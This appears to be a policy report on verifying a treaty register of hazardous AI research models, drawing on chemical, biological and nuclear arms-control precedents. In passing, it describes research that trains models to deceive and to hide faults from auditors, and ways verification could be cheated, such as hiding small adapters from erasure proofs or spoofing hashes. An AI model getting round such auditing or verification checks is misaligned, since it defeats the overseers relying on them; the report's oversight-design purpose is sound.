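| Platform's bill of materials | Hashes of the data, base model, settings, software and results | Whoever runs the platform |
| Trusted execution environment | The program and data that the processor ran | The chip's maker and the authors of the protected software |
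| Step-by-step witness | Fingerprints of the weights and data at every step | The authors of the signing program, and its resistance to tampering |

A signed record of a small fine-tune is most useful for deciding what inspectors should replay. For larger projects, the record may be the only practical evidence for most of the run.

### When the dataset is the hazard

The 6,000 harmful answers used to train HRM-0164 may be more dangerous than the model itself. They total three million tokens of English text and take up about 12 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the space the weights need. Anyone with that file and a suitable base model could train a similar model with a few dollars' worth of rented computing. They could also use the file to train a stronger base model released after the laboratory's experiment, so the dataset could become more dangerous as the original model became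 obsolete.

Deleting a hazardous model's weights would achieve little if someone could cheaply remake the model from a dataset left on a shared drive. Keeping the instructions that the laboratory gave to the AI model that wrote the dataset's answers would create the same problem, and those instructions might fit on one page. A dataset from which someone could cheaply make a hazardous model should have its own entry in the register, with a hash, holders and a retention date. One entry could serve every experiment that used the data.

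Some datasets don't need this treatment. Researchers have already published the data for the best-known emergent-misalignment model organisms, so deleting one laboratory's copy would make no difference. Removing refusals by editing the weights may leave no dangerous dataset, only a short program. The laboratory should therefore judge how much each file would help someone recreate the model, and the national authority should be able to overrule that judgement.

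Replay makes protecting the data more urgent, because it puts everything a thief would need (the dataset, the code and the base model) together on one machine. The inspectors should work on a computer without a network connection, take away only hashes and results, and wipe the machine before they leave.

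## Stated purpose

According to the declaration, the laboratory made HRM-0164 to test whether two auditing methods detect harmful medical advice. An inspector can match the model's hash, trace its base model and replay its training without learning whether this is true. Someone who wanted to spread such advice in a rival country could have trained on the same 6,000 examples and produced the same file. No test of the weights can confirm the purpose, because it depends on what the model's holders intend to do with it.

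Research on deception shows most clearly why a stated purpose is hard to verify. A safety team trains a model to deceive, records which deceptions its auditors miss, and may then train the model to hide them better so that the team can try a stronger audit. A team building a deceptive system for use against an enemy would probably take the same steps. The difference might not appear until the safety team reports its detection rates and the other team deploys its model.

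### Purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemicals present the same difficulty, so the Chemical Weapons Convention makes purpose part of its definition of a weapon. In the text published by the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general-purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include research, medicine, industry, farming, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

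The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* explains that the criterion is deliberately broad so that it covers unknown and future poisons. The treaty also lists specific chemicals, but only to identify those that inspectors routinely check. An AI agreement could likewise combine a broad ban, covering faults that nobody has thought of yet, with a shorter list of models that laboratories must declare.

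Inspectors can check a chemist's stated purpose against the quantity in storage, even though they can't observe the chemist's intentions. For example, a few grams of nerve agent would be consistent with testing gas masks, but several tonnes would be far too much.

The test of type also applies to models. A study of harmful medical advice needs a model that gives such advice, but not one that can also attack computer networks. An inspector might ask why experiment 17 used a model with 70 billion weights when researchers have produced similar faults in models with half a billion. The laboratory could reasonably reply that an audit that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and inspectors could check whether its results support this.

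Quantity is harder to apply because one file can be copied a thousand times overnight. The amount of computing a laboratory uses to run the model is probably a better measure than the number of copies. Suppose the researchers try both auditing methods on the ten checkpoints and the base model, with 5,000 questions each time and 1,000 tokens per question. That comes to 110 million tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so the study needs about 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. One H100 chip would take about four hours at the rate the draft agreement assumes, but generating text is inefficient, so 50 hours is a safer guess. A chatbot with 100,000 users, each using 5,000 tokens a day, would process more than four times the study's total tokens every day.

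### Biodefence reports

The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research but has no inspectorate. Its members instead exchange annual reports called confidence-building measures, which they agreed on in 1986 and later expanded to include a form on biodefence programmes. These reports are the nearest precedent for declaring dangerous research by its purpose, but they are much weaker than a treaty declaration. In August 2025, the head of the convention's support unit told delegates that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" (United Nations transcript, 2025).

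Until 2021, fewer than half of the members reported in any year. The number reporting reached a record 113 in 2024, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) puts the membership at 189. By August 2025, 35 states had never filed a report, down from 62 in 2020.

These figures count reports and don't measure how much each government left out. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts for *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), and many of them worried about false or missing information. Some of the omissions were probably honest, because governments disagree on what counts as biodefence and on whether they have to report at all. Several delegations said they write each report by updating the previous year's. Some interviewees thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything others couldn't already find out.

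Hardly anyone checks the reports. The support unit counts them but has no mandate to analyse their contents. When it polled about 60 national officials, only 7% said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 29% said they never did. Outside experts can't check most of them either, because governments made only 31 of the 104 reports for 2023 public.

The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while party to the Biological Weapons Convention until defectors exposed it. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) blame the failure to detect it on a lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting. Russia told the August 2025 meeting that it had taken part in the convention's annual information exchange every year since 1987, so Moscow was filing reports for the first few of those years while running a weapons programme.

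Similar suspicions persist. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the US State Department had again criticised China for failing to disclose details and raised concerns about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran. Reports with so few details can do little to confirm or dispel such suspicions.

Members have not substantially changed the forms since 1991. In August 2026 they were still arguing about how to handle proposals to update the forms, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The negotiators have one more week of talks, starting on 7 December, before they report to a review conference in 2027.

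### A statement that evidence could contradict

A purpose field containing only "safety research" would have the same weakness as a vague biodefence report. Almost anything an inspector might find would be consistent with it, including new staff, a hundredfold increase in computing or a second round of training to hide the fault. Only something like selling the model or using it in an attack would clearly contradict it, and by then the harm might be done.

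A useful statement would give the hypothesis, the protocol (the planned steps of the study), the expected outputs, the staff, the computing budget and the end date. Experiment 17 might have the following entry.

| Part of the statement | Entry | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The first auditing method detects the fault by checkpoint 3, the second only from checkpoint 6 | The laboratory never compared the two methods |
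| Protocol | Try both methods on ten checkpoints and the base model; do not tell the auditors which is which | Logs of the model talking to members of the public |
| Expected outputs | Detection rates for each method, in a report by 31 August 2027 | No report, or a product built on the model |
| Staff | Eight named researchers | Regular use by someone from the sales department |
| Computing budget | 200 hours on H100 chips, including repeats | Records showing 20,000 hours |
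| End date | 31 August 2027, with all files deleted by 30 September | Anyone running the model in October |

The stated purpose can be true even if the hypothesis turns out to be wrong. If the second method detects the fault at checkpoint 2, the laboratory has still learned something. An inspector should be concerned only if the researchers never tested the hypothesis.

None of this evidence can prove the stated purpose is true. A laboratory could follow its protocol exactly and still give a copy of the model to an intelligence agency to run on other machines. Finding that copy would be part of the wider search for undeclared models.

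Honest researchers will also depart from their plans, because experiments fail and students join halfway through. Inspectors who find a mismatch between the stated purpose and the work should therefore start by asking about it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a suitable procedure. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation.

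Some good research starts without a hypothesis. Emergent misalignment, for example, surprised the experts, so nobody could have described it in advance. Laboratories need a way to declare exploratory work, perhaps with a small computing budget and an end date a few weeks away. Once the researchers find something worth pursuing, they can file a full statement.

Writing a detailed protocol takes time, and a rival who read it might learn which weaknesses worry the laboratory. The register could hold a short summary and a hash of the protocol, while the laboratory would keep the full text and show it to inspectors.

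### When the purpose changes

Under the general-purpose criterion, a chemical made for medicine becomes a weapon if its owner decides to poison people with it, even though the substance is the same. A model's purpose can change just as easily. For example, the team behind HRM-0164 might finish its audit study early and use the model to train a commercial filter for bad medical advice, which might be a good use but is not the one the laboratory declared.

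The laboratory should therefore have to amend its statement before it starts the new work. Annual reporting would be much too slow. Biological Weapons Convention reports are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*. On that schedule, a government that changed a project's purpose in January 2027 would not have to report the change until April 2028, more than six months after the laboratory was due to delete HRM-0164.

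A duty to report every small change would overload the inspectorate with paperwork. Reports of minor changes, such as replacing one researcher or using 220 chip-hours instead of 200, could wait for the quarterly update. A new aim, a much larger budget, a later end date or any use outside the research team should require an amendment in advance. Further training creates a new model, which needs its own entry.

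The register should keep every earlier version of a project's stated purpose, with its date. Otherwise, a laboratory could wait until inspectors announced a visit and then amend its statement to match what they would find. Inspectors can also use the amendments to see how a project has changed. A project that began with eight researchers studying detection and now has 60 people making the model harder to detect deserves a visit, even if the laboratory declared each change on time.

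### Interviews, auditors and former specialists

Inspectors can learn only so much from documents and logs, because the people working on a project know most about its purpose. Articles VIII and IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let governments question and watch researchers directly, though mainly to stop work towards superintelligence.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers train it outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. The Coalition Technical Body would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the body's review. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund or host it or allow anyone to teach or publish it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain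 unrestricted if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

Experiment 17 falls outside these restrictions, since training on bad medical advice doesn't make a model more capable. OpenAI's worst-case study is harder to classify because its purpose was to raise the model's capabilities. A laboratory planning a similar study would need a ruling from the Technical Body, which could also change the boundaries later.

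Article IX sets out ways to check compliance. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring areas, and the Technical Body could track where they work. The two governments could also place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. Each country would need a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, such as a dangerous new fault found by a laboratory.

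Scher and colleagues argue that limits on computing won't hold without limits on research, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. They also cite precedents for the checks. International nuclear inspectors may interview plant operators when looking for undeclared material. From 1994, an international centre helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work, which also made it easier to know where they were.

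Interviews could be a good test of a purpose statement, because it is hard for eight researchers to keep a false story consistent when inspectors ask each of them separately what they did last month and why. An embedded auditor would also notice if the weekly meetings were never about the declared study.

The main objection to these checks is that they intrude on research and expose work unrelated to the treaty. An auditor who spends long enough in a laboratory to judge its purpose will also see its unreleased products and its customers' data. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it might expose proprietary information. A foreign government could also question researchers and follow their careers because of work that was legal when they did it.

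Scher and colleagues concede much of this, calling restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and accepting that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that the restrictions are narrow, that reports would leave out as much sensitive information as possible, and that a researcher's own government could send someone to the interview to prevent misconduct. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom because it could leave ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence.

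That last argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon. Letting a government observe the interviews is also a problem, because a scientist in a secret state programme is unlikely to contradict the official story in front of a state official. Article X of the draft deals with this better. It gives whistleblowers, specifically including people who report false declarations, confidential channels and the prospect of asylum. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, so protecting whistleblowers may be the most valuable measure for checking purpose.

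Tracking specialists is also less practical for hazardous research models than for frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Far more people can fine-tune an existing model. Hugging Face alone had eight million users in April 2025.

A register could work with a milder version of Article IX. Inspectors would interview only the staff named in a purpose statement, and only about that project. Auditors would work only at the few laboratories with the most dangerous models, and nobody would track researchers after they left. This would be much less intrusive, but inspectors might miss a specialist who left a declared project to join a secret one.

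### Cover for prohibited work

A purpose field could make cheating easier. A government that wanted a deceptive model for its intelligence service could declare a plausible safety study as the model's purpose and receive an official serial number. Inspectors would then have a reason to look elsewhere. A more detailed and professional statement might provide better cover.

However, the same government could claim to be doing safety research even without a register, and a purpose field at least commits it to one account. A false written statement can also be a breach in itself, and it is easier to prove than intent. Inspectors would need orders, e-mails or a confession to show that a laboratory meant to deploy a deceptive model, but they might need only the computing records to show that its statement was false. Prosecutors use the same approach when they charge a suspect with lying on a form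 because they can't prove the crime that the lie concealed.

Declaring a model's purpose works only if a false statement has consequences. Biological Weapons Convention negotiators faced this problem in August 2026 when they discussed conflict-of-interest declarations for scientific advisers. CBW Events reports concerns that the declarations would be ineffective without penalties. The delegates also could not agree on whether the country that nominated a dishonest adviser should share the blame. An AI treaty would have to decide whether a government should share the blame when one of its laboratories lied to it.

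The treaty would also have to define "false" carefully. If only deliberate lies counted, inspectors would again have to prove intent. A better rule would treat any serious undeclared mismatch as a breach, whatever the reason, and adjust the penalty to the circumstances. A careless laboratory might have to correct its entry and accept more visits. For serious cases, the draft by Scher and colleagues already provides for sanctions and the surrender of AI hardware.

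A holder could run the declared study and also use the model for something else, and everything in the purpose statement would be true. Drafters could close this loophole by requiring each statement to end with a promise that the holders will use the model for no other purpose. Any other use would then be a breach, though inspectors would still have to discover it.

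## Holders, copies and retention dates

The entry for HRM-0164 probably undercounts the model's copies and the people who can open them, even if everyone at the laboratory is honest. It lists one copy, on storage cluster B, and eight researchers with access. Storage systems commonly keep two or three replicas of a file in case a disk fails, and there are more copies in the backups and on the machines that run the model. The cluster's administrators can usually open the file too, and they are not on the list.

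### What the holder field must cover

The field should begin with the legal owner, which answers to the national authority if something goes wrong. It should then list everyone who can read the files, including administrators and contractors, and every system that stores or runs them, including backups. Listing locations is more useful than listing physical copies, because the number of copies changes whenever software moves data around a cluster.

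A cloud host is a holder even if it never opens the files, because they are stored on its disks. An outside collaborator with a copy needs its own entry, filed through its own government if it is abroad. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That statement identifies the holders but not the machines that store the weights or the people who have access to them.

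Britain's code of practice for AI security calls for firms to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and the connections between them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). The code has no inspectorate to receive the inventory, but a firm that keeps one could use it to fill in much of the declaration's holder field.

Experts disagree about how many people can safely have access to a model's weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 of them. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND notes that most work on a model doesn't require reading the whole file. In experiment 17, auditors who only put questions to the model could use a restricted interface, but anyone studying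 its internals would need the weights. The holder field should therefore distinguish people who can use the model from people who can copy it.

### Why nobody can count the copies

Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors could keep count because a missile is in only one place at a time and takes a factory to replace. They subtracted the destroyed missiles from the declared total to find how many each side still had, apart from any it had never declared. AI chips are similar. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave.

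Copying a file may leave no trace. The computer may record when somebody last opened it, but an administrator can alter that record or attach the disk to another machine that does not record access. An inspector who finds HRM-0164 on cluster B learns that at least one copy exists. Visiting more places may reveal more copies, but it cannot rule out others elsewhere.

Unknown copies matter because, as RAND notes, a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy however well the owner guards the main one. Inspectors can't count copies, so a treaty would do better to make unknown copies useless, or at least hard to remove from the building.

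### Arrangements that make custody mean something

Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. If the laboratory stores HRM-0164 only in encrypted form, an extra copy on a backup tape does little harm. However, the key is even easier to copy than the model, so the laboratory has to protect it in ways that would be impractical for the model.

A holder can keep the decryption key for a model's weights in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without releasing it. The weights still have to be decrypted before the model can run, and a trusted execution environment could do this inside the processor. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly supported this as the next step in protecting weights, although the technology wasn't ready for routine use in mid-2024. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could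 withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, the holder of most concern under a treaty.

The other way is to split the key. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The laboratory receives the value at x = 1, which is 10, the national authority receives the value at x = 2, which is 13, and the inspectorate receives the value at x = 3, which is 16. No holder can work out the key alone, because a line through a single point can cross the y-axis anywhere, but any two holders can combine their values to find the line and recover the 7. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers.

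This two-out-of-three version would be a poor choice for a register because, in a state programme, the laboratory and the national authority are on the same side and could open the model without the inspectorate. The treaty should require all three shares, even though losing one would then mean losing the model. The parties should also combine their shares inside a hardware module, since an ordinary computer used for this could keep a copy of the whole key.

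A laboratory can also confine the model to a declared enclosure, a set of machines with only a few, known connections to the outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The taps would hash all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. Another device would remove hidden signals that these checks can't catch. The proposal covers only the tapped cables, so guards would still have to stop people from carrying disks out.

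RAND also recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, a 140-gigabyte model would take about 39 hours to copy out, long enough for someone to notice, but a 38-kilobyte adapter would take less than a twentieth of a second. Even for large models, RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and how much they obstruct legitimate use.

Access logs can show who opened the model and when, provided nobody can alter them undetected. The laboratory can chain the entries by their hashes, as Philippe and colleagues proposed for declarations, and send the latest hash to the inspectorate every day. This method can't detect events that the software never recorded.

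| Arrangement | What an inspector could confirm | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | The stored file is unreadable, and decrypting it gives the declared hash | Whether anyone kept an unencrypted copy |
| Key in hardware | The module holds the key and refuses to release it | Whether the key existed elsewhere first, or the module has a hidden weakness |
| Split key | Nobody can rebuild the key from the shares without the inspectorate | Whether anyone recorded the whole key when the parties combined their shares |
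| Declared enclosure | Sampled traffic matches the hashes | What left by other routes |
| Chained access log | Nobody has changed old entries since the laboratory filed the hash | Whether the log is complete |

A university could afford encryption and a chained log for HRM-0164. The full set of safeguards makes sense only for something like OpenAI's worst-case models, and even a rich company would struggle to implement it. RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable states, requires stored weights to be kept on a completely isolated network. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve that level.

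### Proving that a device is empty

When the retention date arrives, the laboratory has to delete the model and convince the inspectors that it has. Pressing "delete" usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is. Overwriting is better but can miss data on modern drives, which have spare capacity that users can't reach. NIST's July 2025 draft of the American guidance on wiping storage describes a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of memory, of which the user can address only 900.

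In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik proposed a way for a device to prove that it has overwritten its memory. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold. The device writes this over everything it has stored, then sends it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns every bit has no room left for anything else.

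The proof holds however clever the cheat is, provided that the device's memory has a known, fixed size, nobody has altered its hardware, and it gets no outside help during the test. These assumptions are reasonable for the small sensors that Perito and Tsudik had in mind, but in a data centre a neighbouring machine could store the random data and return it on request.

Sending that much data is also slow. Filling the invented laboratory's 56 terabytes over a ten-gigabit connection would take more than 12 hours. Later protocols instead send a short random seed, which the device uses to compute the data that fills its storage. Someone cheating might then not store the data and recompute each piece when the verifier asks for it. To prevent this, designers make each piece depend on many earlier ones and set a time limit too short for recomputing them.

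In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) also use the time limit to guard against outside help. The verifier asks for random blocks in quick succession, and an answer fetched from a distant machine arrives too late. This replaces the older requirement to cut the device off completely, for example with radio jamming, but it doesn't exclude help from a machine in the next rack with an equally fast connection.

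Most of the testing has been on tiny devices. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) compared seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory, and found that none was best in every setting. In *Memory Wipes*, the engineering firm Amodo Design describes its attempt to adapt the method of Bursuc and colleagues to AI servers. The firm estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Wiping both the memory and the disks could take more than 24 hours, because the firm's test drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed after writing about 12 gigabytes.

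All the storage also has to be wiped at the same time, or a cheat could move the model from the disk under test to another one. A laboratory that wants to delete ten checkpoints and keep 390 therefore has to store the 390 somewhere else during the wipe, and inspectors have to make sure that none of the ten go with them.

Small files are a worse problem. Hiding a 140-gigabyte model on 15 terabytes of storage would leave about 0.9% of the locations without the correct fill data, and some 740 random challenges would have a 99.9% chance of hitting at least one of them. Hiding a 38-kilobyte adapter would affect only about one location in 400 million, so the same confidence would take 2.7 billion challenges, or a month at a thousand a second. Amodo Design also expects that up to a gigabyte of each system, enough to hold thousands of such adapters, will be impossible to wipe because the machine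 needs some software to run the test.

Bursuc and colleagues add that these protocols are not designed to defeat forensic recovery, which might still find traces of the old data. For a small stock of models, destroying the drives while inspectors watch may be simplest. The laboratory's 56 terabytes would fit on a handful of drives. NIST's draft lists melting and incineration among the suitable methods, but advises against shredding except for the least sensitive data, because each fragment of a modern drive can hold so much.

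### Destroying the key instead

If the laboratory has encrypted a model, it can destroy the key and leave the file where it is. NIST calls this cryptographic erase and says it typically takes a fraction of a second. It also makes every encrypted backup unreadable at once, including any the laboratory has forgotten. NIST's draft says it may be the only workable option for cloud storage, where customers can't reach the physical disks.

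For this method, the draft requires the owner to encrypt the data before storing it, because encrypting a file later can leave the original on the drive. The owner must also destroy every copy of the key, since a copy left in a backup or with a third party defeats the method. Researchers would therefore have to encrypt each checkpoint as the training program saved it, and use a separate key for each model so that they could erase one at its retention date and keep the others.

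A split key makes this kind of deletion much more convincing. If opening the model requires all three shares, the inspectorate can destroy its own share and doesn't have to rely on the laboratory's word that the others are gone. NIST's draft raises concerns about keys held outside the storage device. But the final version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), came out in September 2025, and NIST (2025) says it clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable.

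Erasure proofs and key destruction apply only to devices and keys that the inspectors know about. A researcher who had earlier copied the unencrypted weights to a memory stick would still have them, and neither method would reveal the copy. The inspectorate should therefore keep a model's hash after closing its entry. Anyone later found with a matching file would be in breach and could no longer claim that the file was the declared copy.

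### Whether deletion achieves much

Deleting a model's weights does not erase the knowledge of how to make them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, write that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Someone who remembers how the team made HRM-0164 could probably make something similar even if the laboratory had deleted both the weights and the dataset.

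The value of deleting a model therefore depends largely on how hard it would be to make again. Deleting one of OpenAI's worst-case models could remove a model that few thieves could make themselves. Deleting HRM-0164 would mainly leave fewer files to guard. That is still useful, because the risk of theft accumulates. If a laboratory has a 2% chance each year of having its stock stolen, the chance over ten years is about 18%.

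The case for keeping models is that researchers need them. If the laboratory reports that an auditing method detected the fault by checkpoint 3, other researchers can't check this without checkpoint 3. A later team with a better method will want to test it on the same models, since a comparison on different ones would mean little. Inspectors may also need the models, because deleting one destroys the best evidence of whether its declaration was true.

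Exact replay would partly solve this problem, because a laboratory could delete the weights and rebuild the identical file when needed. But it would then have to guard the dataset, which is easier to steal. For cheap fine-tunes, deleting the dataset and keeping a few encrypted checkpoints probably makes more sense than the reverse.

### Extensions and sealed copies

Retention dates tend to slip. In 1996 the World Health Assembly resolved that the last known stocks of smallpox virus, held by one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia, should be destroyed in June 1999. In 1999 it postponed the destruction so that research could continue, and both laboratories still had the virus two decades later. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus that were not listed in any inventory.

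A register needs stricter rules because it would cover thousands of models. A laboratory should have to apply for an extension before the retention date, name the study that needs the model and propose a new date within, say, six months. If the national authority hasn't replied by the retention date, the laboratory should delete the model, since otherwise any delay by the authority would act as an extension. But the laboratory should have to keep any model that inspectors are still investigating.

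For models of lasting scientific value, the laboratory could keep one sealed copy and delete the rest. It would store the encrypted file offline, with the key split among three parties, and open it only for a study that all three had approved. Inspectors could check each year that the file's hash and the physical seals were unchanged. Seals are weak evidence by themselves, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* does not rely on them alone to defend against tampering.

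The inspectorate's share would give it a veto over research, and some governments would object to that. They might accept it for the few models that would be expensive to remake. Storing sealed models in one place would also attract thieves, so each copy should probably stay with the laboratory that made it.

### Models that are already public

Declaring holders, copies and retention dates doesn't work for a model that anyone can download. RAND observes that securing particular copies has no value once a model is public. For the published emergent-misalignment models, the only possible entry in the holder field would be "anyone", and a retention date would be meaningless.

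Such models should still have an entry, because inspectors will keep finding them. With a list of public hashes, an inspector could identify a downloaded file in minutes and either move on or recognise it as the declared parent of a more worrying model. The inspectorate could compile the list itself from model-sharing sites, so thousands of users wouldn't have to report the same file.

A laboratory should need permission to publish a declared model, because nobody can reverse publication. Leaks are harder to deal with. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly. If a leaked model is on public websites, its entry can only help inspectors recognise it. If only one thief has it, the entry should stay open and list an unknown holder, and the laboratory should go on protecting its own copies. In either case the laboratory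 should have to account for the leak, since otherwise it could easily escape the retention rules by leaking the model.

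## Checking declared models against what is held

To check a register, inspectors have to match its entries to files on a disk. American and Russian inspectors checked missiles against declarations in a similar way under the START treaty of 1991 and its successor, New START, which expired in February 2026. No AI agreement has such a procedure, so theirs is probably the best one to adapt, including details such as who may take photographs.

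### Numbered missiles

START required identifying numbers on only one class of weapon, long-range missiles for mobile launchers, which are hard to count because they move. Each country marked every such missile it owned with a unique production number and gave that number to the other side, according to the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* extended the numbers to all long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles and all heavy bombers. Inspectors had the right to read the numbers from a spot their escort chose.

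The two countries also quoted these numbers in the notices they sent each other about their weapons. An inspector who read a number at a base could look it up in the exchanged data. If the data placed that missile somewhere else, or did not list it, the owner had to explain why. Each side could make 18 inspections a year (US State Department, 2010). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, American inspectors had 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with about 70 under START, so they could visit about half of the 35 each year.

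One advantage of a hash over a painted number is that a laboratory can't attach a declared hash to a different model, whereas an owner could paint the same number on two missiles and make sure that inspectors never saw both.

The missile checks depended on the host letting inspectors in. Russia blocked inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister still saw no grounds for formal nuclear arms talks, although the American, Russian and Chinese presidents had just promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The drafters of an AI treaty should expect similar refusals. Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself,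 so that a state could not avoid a finding by keeping inspectors out.

### An inspection of the invented laboratory

Inspectors would start by freezing the laboratory's storage. New START gave the host one hour, after inspectors named a site, to stop removing missiles and any closed vehicle large enough to hide one. An hour is far too long for files, because over a ten-gigabit connection the invented laboratory could send away 32 of its 400 models in that time, or fetch back models it had been keeping at an undeclared site. The freeze would have to begin within minutes. An administrator could make the existing storage read-only, and guards could stop anyone from carrying out a disk. Researchers could keep working if they saved new files to a separate disk, which the inspectors would list.

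The inspectors would then draw entries from the register at random. Neither side should control the draw, because the host might steer it away from a false entry and the inspectors might steer it towards commercial secrets. A digital coin toss would solve this. Each side picks a long random number and gives the other side the number's hash, so that neither can change its number after seeing the other's. They then reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes and add them together. A program uses the sum to choose the entries.

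For each entry drawn, the laboratory's staff would show the inspectors where the file is. A machine would write the weights in the canonical format and compute the hash, and the inspectors would compare it with the one in the register. If the file is missing, the laboratory may have deleted it early or moved it somewhere it didn't declare. If the hash doesn't match, a researcher may have trained the model further and overwritten the original, leaving the laboratory with an undeclared model. Both findings could have innocent causes, so the inspectors would ask for the logs before accusing anyone.

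A correct hash, like a valid signature, is no evidence that the description in the entry is true, so the inspectors also have to run the model to see whether it behaves as described.

### How many entries to check

Suppose a register has N entries, of which d are false, and inspectors check n of them at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Of these, C(N − d, n) contain no false entry. If the check always recognises a false entry, the chance of finding at least one is

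1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

For the invented laboratory, N is 400. If eight entries are false and inspectors check 60, the chance that they find at least one false entry is about 73%. If only one entry is false, the chance is 15%, the same as the share of entries they check.

| Entries checked | Chance of finding at least one of eight false entries | Chance of finding a single false entry | Time to hash the files at 1 GB per second |
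|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 57% | 10% | 1.6 hours |
| 60 | 73% | 15% | 2.3 hours |
| 124 | 95% | 31% | 4.8 hours |
| 380 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 14.8 hours |
| 400 | 100% | 100% | 15.6 hours |

The 60 sampled models take up 8.4 terabytes, which a machine can hash in about 2.3 hours. Hashing the other 340 would take 13 more hours, mostly unattended, and the result would no longer depend on which models were sampled. At a laboratory of this size, inspectors should hash everything. They need to sample only for slower work, such as running the models, or when the register is much larger.

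Sampling works well on large registers if the false entries are a fixed share of the total. When 2% of entries are false, finding at least one with 95% confidence takes 124 checks in a register of 400 and only about 150 in a register of 40,000. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) similarly calculate that 3,200 random checks of data-centre traffic records would detect false reports in 0.1% of them with 96% probability, whatever the total number of records. But a cheat may need only one false entry, and a sample of 150 from a register of 40,000 would have a 0.4% chance of including it.

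Inspectors can improve their chances of finding a false entry by drawing one checkpoint from each experiment instead of drawing 40 entries from the whole register. The laboratory's entries fall into 40 experiments with ten checkpoints each, and a laboratory that lies about an experiment will probably lie about most of its checkpoints. If all eight false entries come from one experiment, this method gives an 80% chance of finding one of them, compared with 57% for drawing from the whole register. If the eight come from different experiments, the chance is still about 57%.

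Drawing a new sample of 60 on each of four visits a year also raises inspectors' chance of finding a single false entry from 15% to 48%. Whether that would deter a laboratory depends on the consequences of being caught.

### Whose machine computes the hash

A machine has to read all 140 gigabytes of a model to compute its hash. If the machine belongs to the inspectors, the host will worry that it keeps a copy of the weights. The weights contain most of what the laboratory knows about its base model, so the copy could be commercially valuable as well as dangerous. The inspectors will worry about using the host's machine, because a program on it could look up the declared hash in the register and print it without reading the file.

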